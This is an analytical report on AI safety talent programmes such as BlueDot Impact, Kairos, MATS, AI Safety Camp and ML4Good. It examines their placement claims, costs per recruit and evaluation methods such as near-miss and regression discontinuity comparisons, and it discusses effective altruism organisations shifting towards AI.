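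BlueDot could not have grown so much with its early methods. In 2022, two people spent two weeks reading applications, and another spent three months on logistics. BlueDot also struggled to find facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people it knew. Software now handles most of the administration, including assessing applicants against set criteria, and BlueDot employs teaching fellows who each lead five to ten courses. With eight people in a group, one fellow can teach 40 to 80 people.

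A good facilitator does not have to be a senior researcher, so BlueDot can expand without taking up senior researchers' time, which limits MATS and SPAR. However, BlueDot produces many graduates who would need a senior researcher for their next step.

According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By November 2026, more than 10,000 people had taken its courses. The largest known contribution to this growth is a three-year grant of $25,649,888, which BlueDot received in 2025 and Good Ventures lists in its records. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total and plans to grow to 50 staff within a year.

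Some of the money now goes to people who have finished a course. BlueDot offers up to $20,000 for a small project, and between $20,000 and $200,000 for someone who wants to leave a job and move into the field, start an organisation or explain AI risk to the public. BlueDot expected to give away $4 million in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It also runs in-person programmes, such as a four-day event that helps people decide how to contribute.

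BlueDot Impact's new work seems consistent with its aims at launch, which already included finding things for participants to do after the courses. It now says that "training alone isn't enough". A grant may also do more than another course for an able person who knows what to do next but can't afford to do it. But BlueDot now both trains people and decides which of them to fund, so it needs good evidence about which graduates succeed, and why.

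### One graduate in four

BlueDot Impact says on its home page that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It does not say what makes a role impactful, which graduates it counted or how it learned what roles they took, as Laura Thomas-Walters also noted in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes.

If that figure covered all 10,000 participants, about 2,500 of them would have found such roles. That is nearly the size of the whole field, which BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimates at two to three thousand full-time workers. A job advertisement from 2025, when BlueDot Impact had trained about 5,000 people, said that around 1,000 of them were in "high-impact jobs". The number of alumni has since doubled, but the number in relevant work has apparently fallen, as BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* page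 lists only "100s" of alumni as working on making AI go well.

The most likely explanation is that BlueDot uses several definitions. A high-impact job might be in biosecurity or in a government department that has little to do with AI. "Graduates" might mean only people who completed a course, or only those who answered a survey. The 25% might describe recent cohorts that BlueDot chose more carefully. Any of these would be a legitimate way to calculate the figure if BlueDot stated it, but for now applicants can't use the 25% to estimate their chances.

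BlueDot has published a much better study of its 2022 course on AI alignment. *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows all 342 people offered a place, including any who dropped out. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked everyone up online, surveyed the alumni, and found 123 (36%) working on AI safety roughly full time.

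Of the 105 additional people, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot claims only that it helped them enter the field sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. According to the body of the study, most of them would not have entered the field without the course, but the conclusion counts all 20, even though "most" could mean as few as 11.

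Even the lower number would be a good result for one course, but it is hard to confirm. BlueDot had no reliable attendance record for 2022, so some of the successful alumni may have done very little of the course. People who apply for a course on AI alignment are already interested in it, even if they have made no career plans. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that for this reason "you'll never know the counterfactual" of the steps people took because of it. That seems too pessimistic to me, since BlueDot rejected 108 applicants that year and could look them up in the same way. They would not be a perfect comparison, but if a fifth of them had also entered the field, the 36% would be much less impressive.

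### What each placement costs

The 2022 course cost about £440 a student, or £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people who joined the field, and between £7,500 and £13,700 for each person who would not have joined without the course. Few activities in AI safety cost so little, though the figures are four years old and the total may leave out some staff costs.

More recent figures give only upper or lower limits on costs. Before its large grant BlueDot had raised about $9 million, and by the end of 2024 it had trained about 4,800 people, so it had spent at most about $2,000 per participant. Kairos gave $1.4 million to student groups in the period when it trained its first 600 people. Its total costs were higher, because that sum leaves out salaries and SPAR.

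| Programme | Cost per participant | Cost per reported placement |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course | £440 | £1,400 |
| All BlueDot courses to the end of 2024 | at most $2,000 | at most $8,000, if 25% found roles |
| Kairos | at least $2,300 | at least $17,500 |

The comparison that makes BlueDot look cheaper is unfair to Kairos. Kairos counted only jobs at organisations it considers committed to AI safety, whereas BlueDot's "impactful roles" may include far more. Kairos's grants also paid for the activities of ordinary group members, who are not counted in the 600. The two organisations take people at different stages, too. A software engineer who takes a BlueDot course can apply for jobs the next month, while a first-year student in a Pathfinder group may be years away from a job.

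They also share many of their successes. A student might join a group that Kairos supports, take a BlueDot course, do a SPAR project and then go on to MATS. If she gets a job, all three organisations can count it, so the field as a whole spends more on each placement than you would estimate from any one organisation's figures.

### Rejection

Neither organisation's figures include the people it turned away. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, so it probably rejected more than 5,000 people. Kairos says many of the additional applications were weak, but that the number of strong ones also rose. BlueDot offered places to three-quarters of applicants in 2022, so rejection was a much smaller problem for its courses.

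Rejected applicants lose little time if applying takes an hour, as Pathfinder expects of its form. The greater danger is that good people conclude they wouldn't be useful in the field. If only 1% of SPAR's 5,000 rejected applicants would have entered the field but give up after being rejected, the loss is 50 people, well over half the number of jobs in Kairos's retrospective. The 1% is invented, and people who give up after one rejection may not have stayed long anyway. But the example shows how a programme with thousands of applicants could undo much of its good work without noticing, because it tracks only the people it accepts.

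Many fellowships recommend BlueDot's courses in their rejection letters. This is good advice for beginners, but discouraging for people who have already taken the courses. Kairos wants to give rejected applicants a better option through Talent Commons, a candidate database it was testing with several organisations in 2026. If one programme has no room for an applicant, another could find them there. People will be able to see everything in their own profile, add to it and opt out.

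The database could greatly help strong applicants who narrowly miss a place, but it could also spread mistakes. Programmes don't predict very well who will do good work, and at present an applicant misjudged by one can start afresh with the next. If most employers come to rely on the database, as Kairos hopes, one poor assessment might hurt an applicant's chances with many of them, and opting out might look suspicious. Showing employers what applicants have done, but not how earlier programmes scored them, would avoid most of these problems.

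### More graduates than jobs

People who do get a place on a programme then have to find work. SPAR alone would train more than 1,000 people a year if it ran two rounds, and BlueDot has taught about 5,000 in the past two years. The field gains between 275 and 750 people a year. Many participants are still studying or never intended to change jobs, but a large number must be competing for very few jobs.

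In its *Startup studio* post, BlueDot Impact argued that the number of people working full time on AI safety needs to rise from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030. The field would have to more than double every year for five years, but it has recently grown by 20–30% a year. At $150,000 per person per year, a field of 100,000 people would cost $15 billion a year. The main AI safety funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so governments and AI companies would have to employ most of the new people.

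The world may well need that many people working on AI safety, but there are too few jobs for them. BlueDot's grants for new organisations and Kairos's planned incubator address this shortage more directly than more courses would, although new organisations take time to start hiring.

A surplus of graduates does little harm if the training was short. An engineer or civil servant who spends 30 hours on a BlueDot course and then stays in their job has lost a few evenings, and may use what they learned at work. A surplus does much more harm to people who have given up a career or a degree.

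### Pressure to choose early

Kairos partly attributes its shorter estimate of training time to people taking greater risks. It reports that more people are dropping out of university to work on AI safety, or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain. It takes this as evidence that supporting young people produces results sooner than it expected. The Seeding Initiative similarly finds it "not uncommon" for the most talented to go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6–12 months.

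Kairos gains from quick career changes, while the student is harmed most if the change proves a mistake, though nothing suggests that Kairos tells students to leave university. A 19-year-old who joins a group, makes friends there and hears that only a few years remain may find it hard to say that they would rather finish their degree or work on something else. In the comments on Kairos's announcement, it was defended by someone who runs a university group, advises others and does not work for Kairos. In their experience, Kairos teaches people to judge how their work affects the world and doesn't simply try to produce more researchers. Kairos also screens applicants for how much they care about the cause, which helps to keep out people who mainly want a job but may also favour those who committed early.

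The case for choosing early depends on when AI overtakes human researchers. If that happens in 2028, a student who waits to finish a degree may miss the chance to contribute. If it happens in 2038, the degree will probably have been worth the wait, and the field will have lost little. Students can't know which will happen, so they do best with steps they can reverse, such as a part-time SPAR project or a leave of absence with a right to return.

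BlueDot's transition grants also make leaving a job less risky by giving professionals some time to find another. Pathfinder's budgets pay for a group's meals and rooms, but an undergraduate who leaves university has no comparable protection.

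## What evaluations show: AI Safety Camp and an audit of 17 programmes

Kairos and BlueDot Impact can count the alumni who found jobs, but they have little evidence of how many would have found them anyway. AI Safety Camp, which has much less money, asked outsiders to estimate that number. Since 2018 the camp has put people interested in AI safety into small teams, each with a research lead and a project. It now runs part time and online, which suits people who want to try research without leaving a job. Its organisers accept research leads who would be too junior to mentor at MATS, so the shortage of senior researchers limits it less. It grew from 32 participants in its fourth round to 130 in its ninth, although no major funder has supported it.

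### One participant in thirteen

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to assess the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to work out how many participants had become safety researchers because of the camp.

They began by surveying people from every round, but only 24 of the 249 participants replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, so four in 24 is probably too high. If the camp made no difference to anyone who did not reply, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6%.

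For the second method, which did not depend on replies, Arb's researchers looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which met online and had ended long enough ago for results to show. Of these participants, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project and work that followed from it. The assessors excluded 13 who already had research experience in AI or a related field. The remaining eight, or 7.9% of the 101, had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton estimated a rate of 5–10% for future camps, with 70% confidence.

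With only eight successes, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 4–15%. A larger uncertainty is whether those eight would have become researchers without the camp. Arb's researchers judged this from their histories, but did not track similar people who had not attended. They conceded that the camp attracts people who are already interested, some of whom may not have needed it. They also counted publications without judging their quality, and this method misses anyone who went into policy or engineering and published nothing.

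Even so, the assessment is more convincing than a placement rate, because the assessors tried to exclude people who were already heading into the field. By their count, 71% of survey respondents did some work on AI safety, at least as a side project. A programme that wanted to look good could have reported that figure and ignored the 7.9%. Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised by the number of clear exceptions. Some of these people went on to good jobs. Fabien Roger, whom the assessors considered typical of the eight, was working at Redwood Research by then.

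Arb Research disclosed a conflict of interest. Both its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. The directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication. Leech, a founder of Arb, was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. The conflict probably had little effect on the main estimate, since Holton investigated independently and relied mostly on the 101 histories.

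### What a new researcher costs

The organisers had proposed budgets of between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. Assuming 100 participants a year, of whom 5–10% become researchers, each new researcher would cost $6,000–$12,000 on the smallest budget and $30,000–$60,000 on the largest.

| Annual budget | If 5 people become researchers | If 10 do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

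Arb's summary gives the two middle figures, "roughly $12–30K per researcher". This range pairs the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one, which assumes that more money improves the rate. It may, but nobody has tested that. If the rate is the same at both budgets, the larger one costs $30,000–60,000 per researcher. Even if more money does improve the rate as assumed, raising the budget from $60,000 to $300,000 would add five researchers for $240,000, or $48,000 each.

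The assessors looked for a similar estimate for MATS to judge whether the camp was cheap, but could not find one. They instead compared the camp with Long-Term Future Fund grants to people who wanted to learn the skills for safety work, which cost an average of $53,000 for a year. This comparison favours the grants because it assumes that each one produces a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. Even so, the camp costs about the same or less.

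It also compares two stages of the same career. One reader of the assessment left a job, spent four months on a camp project and learning the basics, attended two rounds of MATS, and then did about a year of grant-funded independent research. The camp may have started this path, but it paid for little of it.

The value of a recruit is even less certain than the cost. In the comments on the assessment, a rough calculation assumed that each $30,000 recruit would do ten years of research, or 333 years of research per $1 million. Another commenter objected that a standard model of such programmes discounts future work heavily, because later research may come too late to help. With a discount of 20% a year, and counting only half of the recruits as researchers, the result fell to about 75 years. If recruits take three years to get started, that figure roughly halves, to about a ninth of the original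 estimate for the same number of recruits.

Others doubted that anyone could evaluate the camps as one programme, because their leadership, format and participants had changed so much. Holton shared this concern, so the main estimate uses three similar online camps. But one alumnus thought the main benefit was the encouragement to attempt research at all, and guessed that this worked twenty times better in person. The estimate may therefore be a poor guide to in-person camps.

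### What other programmes publish

In September 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, Pathfinder, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, the technical bootcamp ARENA and the Horizon policy fellowship. Thomas-Walters was an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to search for the programmes' published results and checked every figure against the original page.

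| What the programme publishes | Number of programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures that it chose before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Every programme that claimed to have changed participants' careers relied on what participants themselves reported. Some of the highest figures appeared where readers were least able to check them. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, gave its 90% placement rate only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for work on European AI policy, gave its 70% figure in a donation appeal, though it specified that this meant 58 of 83 alumni. Some organisations published different figures for the same thing on different pages, which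 Thomas-Walters attributed to updates rather than dishonesty.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that better-funded programmes tended to share fewer details. Only AI Safety Camp, which had one of the smallest budgets, had commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS said the camp commissioned it because its fundraising had mostly failed, and that richer programmes had no such need. He added that MATS has the most money of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data. If Kidd is right about the camp, the pattern also reflects badly on funders, who evidently gave large grants without requiring programmes to publish better evidence.

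The audit covers only what programmes publish, and they may have unpublished evidence. A programme without a comparison group may still have an effect, but outsiders can't tell whether it changed participants' careers or selected people who would have succeeded anyway.

### Selection or training

If a fellowship chose its fellows carefully and then cancelled the programme the day before it began, many of them would still go on to work in AI safety, because they had been selected for ability, relevant experience and commitment. If the fellowship looked them up two years later, it could report a respectable placement rate without having run the programme.

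A real placement rate reflects both this selection effect and the effect of training. If a programme's applications double while the number of places stays the same, staff can choose people with stronger records. The placement rate will then tend to rise even if the teaching is no better.

Thomas-Walters found a hint of this in MATS's survey of early alumni. The 30% who would have come without a stipend are presumably among the most likely to have entered the field another way.

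### Comparing people just above and below the line

To separate the effect of training from that of selection, a study must compare participants with similar people who did not take part. Programmes already have records of such people, because they score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters proposed a near-miss comparison between applicants just above a programme's acceptance line and those just below it.

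It assumes that the last person admitted and the first person rejected are about equally good. Evidence on selection in the field supports this. One senior researcher rated 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly moved, but individual ratings changed considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two people who turned out best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If experts misjudge people by that much after working with them, a difference of one or two points on an application form can't mean much.

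The study would go roughly as follows:

1. Decide what counts as success before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Take the scores from a past round and pick out the applicants closest to the line on each side.
3. Look everyone up in public sources such as LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Ideally, the person doing this should not know who got in.
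4. Subtract the success rate of the near-misses from that of the people admitted.

For example, a fellowship might narrowly accept 50 applicants and narrowly reject another 50. If 40 of those accepted (80%) and 30 of those rejected (60%) work in the field eighteen months later, the fellowship appears to have raised the chance of doing so by 20 percentage points, much less than its 80% placement rate might suggest.

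With so few people, some of that difference could be luck. The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.089,

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2 to 38 points. The programme might be transforming careers or making almost no difference. Worse, if the true effect were ten points, say from 70% to 80%, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant result. Someone would then probably announce that the fellowship did not work. As one commenter pointed out, that would be a mistake, because failing to detect an effect is not the same as showing that there is none.

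Larger groups narrow the interval, but slowly. Getting it down to five points either way would take about 600 people in each group. LASR Labs admits 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so either would need many years to reach that number alone. Ten programmes could reach it at once if each contributed 60 people from each side of the line, but they would learn only their average effect, not which of them worked best.

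MATS could get a useful answer sooner by comparing people it offered places with people on its waiting list. Its summer 2026 round had about 120 offers and a waiting list of 63. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be 6 to 34 percentage points. Three rounds of that size would narrow it to about 12 to 28. People who turned down an offer or later got in from the waiting list would have to be analysed separately.

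Many near-misses will also have done another fellowship instead. Of the 647 alumni Clay looked up for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About 15% of the MATS alumni had done one before MATS, and 20% of those from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, did another afterwards. Someone MATS rejects may well go to ERA. The study would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best option, which matters to someone deciding whether to fund MATS in particular. But it would understate what fellowships achieve together, because the comparison group would include many people trained by other fellowships.

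### Regression discontinuity

A simple near-miss comparison is still slightly biased in the programme's favour, because the people admitted had slightly higher scores. A regression discontinuity design removes this bias by using the whole pattern of scores around the admission cutoff to test whether the success rate jumps exactly at that point.

Let *S* be an applicant's score and *c* the cut-off. Let *D* be 1 for people admitted and 0 for the rest, and let *Y* be 1 for those who later work in the field. The usual equation is

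*Y* = *a* + *τD* + *b*(*S* − *c*) + *gD*(*S* − *c*) + error.

The term *b* measures how quickly the chance of success rises with the score among rejected applicants, and *g* is the difference in that slope for admitted applicants. With both slopes accounted for, *τ* is the jump in that chance at the cut-off, which is the estimated effect of getting in.

In the example with 50 people on each side, suppose the cut-off is 70 and everyone scored within five points of it, with near-misses averaging 67.5 and fellows 72.5. Suppose also that on both sides each extra point goes with a rise of two percentage points in the chance of success. The five-point difference in average scores then accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points. Extending each group's trend line to the cut-off gives a 65% chance of success for someone who just misses and 75% for someone who just gets in, so the fellowship's effect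 is 10 percentage points, not 20.

Fitting a separate line on each side of the cutoff roughly doubles the width of the interval when scores are evenly spread, so it would now extend from about −25 to 45 points. Restoring the original width would take four times as many people. A researcher could include applicants further from the cutoff, but they are less alike, and the result would depend more on whether straight lines fit the data.

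This design also needs a cut-off that strongly affects who gets a place. MATS uses a numerical score to choose the 600 or so applicants who go forward to mentors, but according to the unsigned analysis of MATS selection, mentors ranked almost nobody from the bottom tenths of that group. Suppose that clearing the cut-off raises the chance of a fellowship by two percentage points, and that a fellowship raises the chance of a safety career by 20. The chance of a safety career would then differ by only 0.4 of a percentage point between people just above and just below the line, which no realistic study could detect. It would be better to compare people near the cut-off in the mentors' final ranking, because that cut-off determines who gets a fellowship.

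One commenter with experience of technical hiring pointed out that people on a panel can use the same label for different qualities, and that their standards drift as members change. Random disagreement between scorers does little harm here, and even helps to make the two groups alike. Drift matters more when a study combines rounds or programmes, because a score of 80 may not mean the same thing from one year to the next. Measuring each applicant's distance from the cut-off in their own round would remove much of this problem.

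Economists have done this on a large scale. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) compares barely admitted with barely rejected applicants across all 35 public universities in Texas, which used different cut-offs. Admission made the typical applicant near the cut-off 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree and eventually raised their earnings by 8%. AI safety programmes have far fewer applicants, but the method of combining many separate cut-offs is the same.

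Past applicants gave their details to apply, not to take part in research. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends that a programme either ask for fresh consent or document a legal basis for the study, and that it hide people's identities during the analysis and report no individual results. New application forms could include a box to tick for consent to research.

### Lotteries and changes over time

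Random assignment would avoid most of the statistical difficulties. A programme with 100 suitable applicants and 50 places could draw lots, and any later difference between winners and losers would come from the programme or from chance. Athey and Palikot (2026), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, did this with two oversubscribed programmes in Poland that help women move into technology jobs. After twelve months, employment in technology was 15 percentage points higher among women admitted to the mentoring programme than among those who lost the draw, and 11 points higher among women admitted to the other programme, which helped participants demonstrate their skills. AI safety fellows may benefit less, since many are already committed to the field, but the study shows that a career programme can run a lottery and measure the result within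 a year.

Some commenters on the audit thought a lottery would be unfair to the strongest applicant, who might lose. Others replied that rankings near the cutoff are mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance may be no less fair. One suggested giving the losers a certificate showing they were good enough.

Thomas-Walters knew of one study from effective altruism that came close to a proper comparison. In 2024 Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed people who did and did not attend EAGx conferences, which are regional effective altruism events. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If attendees' involvement rose by five points and non-attendees' rose by three, the estimated effect of the conference is two points.

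This removes any initial difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed equally without the conference. Someone who has just become excited about effective altruism is more likely to attend, and also more likely to become involved without attending. Applicants the conferences narrowly rejected could have served as a comparison group, but Fodor and Tidmarsh did not use them.

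None of these methods accounts for replaceability, because they follow applicants rather than jobs, and measuring it requires asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, what they would have done if the candidate had not applied. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has come nearest to this, reporting 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. Thomas-Walters also proposed measuring how long vacancies stay open and how often employers have to readvertise them.

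### Speed, mentors and the best participants

Kidd objected that the audit judged MATS against a goal that was not its main one. MATS aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. Kidd had made a similar point in 2024 about Arb's assessment, arguing that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few good mentors. MATS therefore chooses people who are already strong and gives them what they need to progress quickly. Kidd also argued that these people would go elsewhere if they had a better option.

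This is a good reason not to judge MATS only by how many extra people enter the field. If it saved each fellow in a cohort of 120 six months, the cohort would add 60 years of work, even if all of them would eventually have entered the field anyway. But measuring speed also requires a comparison. In MATS's survey, 10% of alumni thought it had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months, but they were guessing what would have happened without it. Thomas-Walters replied that Kidd's aim makes a near-miss study easier, since it is easy to observe how many months each group took to find a first job.

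Someone with a background in global health urged MATS to randomise one round of admissions. Kidd thought this would do more harm than good. MATS's mentors are volunteers, they choose their own fellows, and the best of them will not work with anyone they consider second-rate. Kidd considers the mentors MATS's main clients and thinks they are harder to find than good fellows. The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so a cohort with slightly worse fellows might be a serious loss.

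Those are strong objections to a lottery. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, they do not apply to a study of past applicants, which would change nobody's place and take up no mentor's time. But the global health commenter noted that a programme could analyse its own records in private and publish the result only if it was flattering. To prevent this, the programme would have to announce its outcome measures and method before anyone looked at the data.

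Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never published the results. Kidd thought these investigations might be better than an independent analysis, because assessing the value of safety work requires close knowledge of the research. Experts still disagree, for example, about whether training AI models on human feedback has made the world safer. A critic answered that a grantmaker tries to pick the best available grants, which is a different job from measuring what would have happened without those grants. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but doubted anyone could easily hire one. Another commenter wished Coefficient would at least publish its analyses of grants above $10 million.

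Kidd is right that outsiders may struggle to judge whether a piece of research reduces risk, but counting how many rejected applicants now work in the field doesn't require research expertise. Coefficient's unpublished work may include such a count, but applicants, other donors and other programmes can't learn from it while it stays private.

Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, raised a harder objection. They said that the best three people in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the programme exists mostly for those three. A near-miss study would compare the 15th applicant with the 16th, so it would show nothing about the top three. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism raised the same concern.

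Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admission cutoff. That may be true of their chance of entering the field, but the total benefit could still be greater for the strongest applicants. If a star is worth twenty ordinary researchers, a fellowship that raises the star's chance of joining by only two percentage points has an expected gain of 0.4 of an ordinary researcher. Raising an ordinary fellow's chance by 20 points adds 0.2. A study of near-miss applicants would measure only the smaller gain.

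How much this matters depends on whether programmes can recognise their stars in advance. The ML4Good assessor could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who later became one of the best. But in the ratings of 60 junior researchers, one of the eventual top two had started below average. If stars are that hard to spot, some will be near the admission cutoff, where a large enough study would include them.

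A near-miss study is therefore most useful for deciding whether a programme should grow, because the people the programme would add are similar to those it now narrowly rejects. To decide whether the programme should exist at all, a funder would also need careful case histories of its most successful alumni, including what they had been planning to do instead.

### ML4Good publishes its assessment

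The audit immediately prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment of its own impact that it had already done for a funding application. The assessment includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to adjust for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and an explanation of the method's limits. ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps. It had no comparison group, but said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

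ML4Good is unusually well placed to do this. It runs about twelve bootcamps a year with two full-time staff. A bootcamp typically attracts 130–150 applications, from which ML4Good interviews about 40 people and admits about 20. The average bootcamp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. If each bootcamp brought one person into the field who would not otherwise have entered it, the cost would be €30,000 per recruit, close to the top of Arb's middle range for AI Safety Camp.

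The 20 or so people whom ML4Good interviews and then turns down are a natural comparison group. Over a year there would be about 240 of them and as many participants. Groups of that size would give an interval of at most nine points either way, so ML4Good could learn something useful without waiting for other programmes to join. The comparison would need some care, because some rejected applicants may get into a later bootcamp and the interviewers presumably preferred people who seemed more committed.

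Clay called the fellowships' counterfactual impact "the Golden Egg" and asked for collaborators to help measure it. Several fellowship leaders told Clay that they wanted to know this too. Clay's dataset already follows hundreds of people who were admitted, so it could provide half of what a larger study would need. The other half is a list of rejected applicants, which only the programmes have. Kairos's planned candidate database, Talent Commons, could eventually supply this information for applicants who agree to take part.

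Between the audit and early December 2026, none of the 17 programmes appears to have published a comparison with rejected applicants. The newest dataset, published on 2 December in Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, covers the research themes of projects at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, but not what the fellows went on to do. Coefficient Giving has said that applicants to one of its careers programmes monitor their results in very different ways, and that it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards. As the main funder of many of these programmes, it could ask them to record the same outcomes for people they accept and people they narrowly reject.

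## Effective altruism organisations turn towards AI

Many people who run these programmes came to AI safety through effective altruism. Ryan Kidd of MATS read about AI at school, but did not expect human-level systems soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. He also helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland.

Effective altruists ask how to do the most good. They try to care impartially about everyone's welfare, including that of animals and future generations, and to change their minds when the evidence changes. They have worked mostly on global health, factory farming, pandemics and AI. In principle, work on any of these causes could turn out to do the most good, and people do move between them. *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (Zach Robinson, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents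 had changed their main cause since joining.

This openness helped the movement recruit people whom the AI safety field could not reach by itself. Robinson regarded AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros", though a friend spent years trying to interest him in it. He later took a job at Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help others as much as he could. There he spent many hours talking to people who shared his values and worried about AI, and they changed his mind. Many of them were vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor. In 2024 he became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and supports its local groups.

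Donors close to the movement also provided most of the field's money, through Open Philanthropy and, for a few months in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also gave career advice on many others. On 20 March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

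80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AI mainly because of timing. According to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its staff thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside its other topics.

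80,000 Hours therefore planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep old articles online but display them less prominently, and would still list other jobs on its job board but apply a higher standard to them. It would still cover biosecurity where AI adds to the danger. 80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet", and referred people interested in other causes to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

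Effective altruism could lose some of the new members that 80,000 Hours brought in. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than named any other factor (80,000 Hours, 2025). Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's website, guessed that 80,000 Hours' contribution to the movement's growth would fall at least slightly. Koehler had already dropped plans to update the site's page on building effective altruism.

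The early results mostly concern reach. A 34-minute video about a scenario called AI 2027 had 5.1 million views by the time of the review, and people spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' material in the first part of 2025 as in all of 2024. 80,000 Hours grew from about 37 full-time equivalents in 2024 to 50 staff by early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. The update's survey of employers found about 181 more people who had found jobs through the job board, but also more weak applicants than before.

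Headhunting, in which staff suggest candidates to employers, is closest to the new aim. The team ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025, about 50 a quarter. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (De Santis, 2026) reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter, and more than 40 people whom the service had helped to place since 2025. About half of the people eventually hired for the jobs it searched for had never been in its database.

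None of this shows whether 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI has succeeded. That depends on whether it now brings more good people into AI work than it would have by giving broader advice. Broader advice may have recruited people like Robinson, who would not have opened a website about AI.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays broad

CEA kept its general mission. Its board had been open to other directions while searching for a new chief executive, but in August 2024 Robinson committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting a way of thinking about how to do good rather than one particular answer. *Stewardship*, a March 2025 strategy by Robinson and Oscar Howie, again ruled out turning CEA into an AI organisation. Robinson thought people from different causes learned from one another. For example, AI safety campaigners had asked animal-welfare campaigners how to press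 companies into making voluntary commitments.

AI still gets more attention from CEA than any other cause, and Robinson expected that to continue. A third of the main-stage content at CEA's 2023 EA Global conferences covered general topics. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk (about 43% of the total), 21% about global health and 15% about animal welfare. In 2024 CEA devoted its San Francisco Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities, but the 2025 conference there had no such theme.

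It is unclear how much CEA spends on AI. *Building sustainable momentum* (Robinson and Howie, 2026) puts its operating costs for 2025 at $21.8 million but does not break them down by cause. A complete breakdown would be artificial, since one conference serves people from every cause, but CEA could easily publish the share of sessions on AI each year and the causes its participants go on to work on. CEA reports that the number of people taking part at each level of involvement rose by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%, while spending on the same activities hardly changed.

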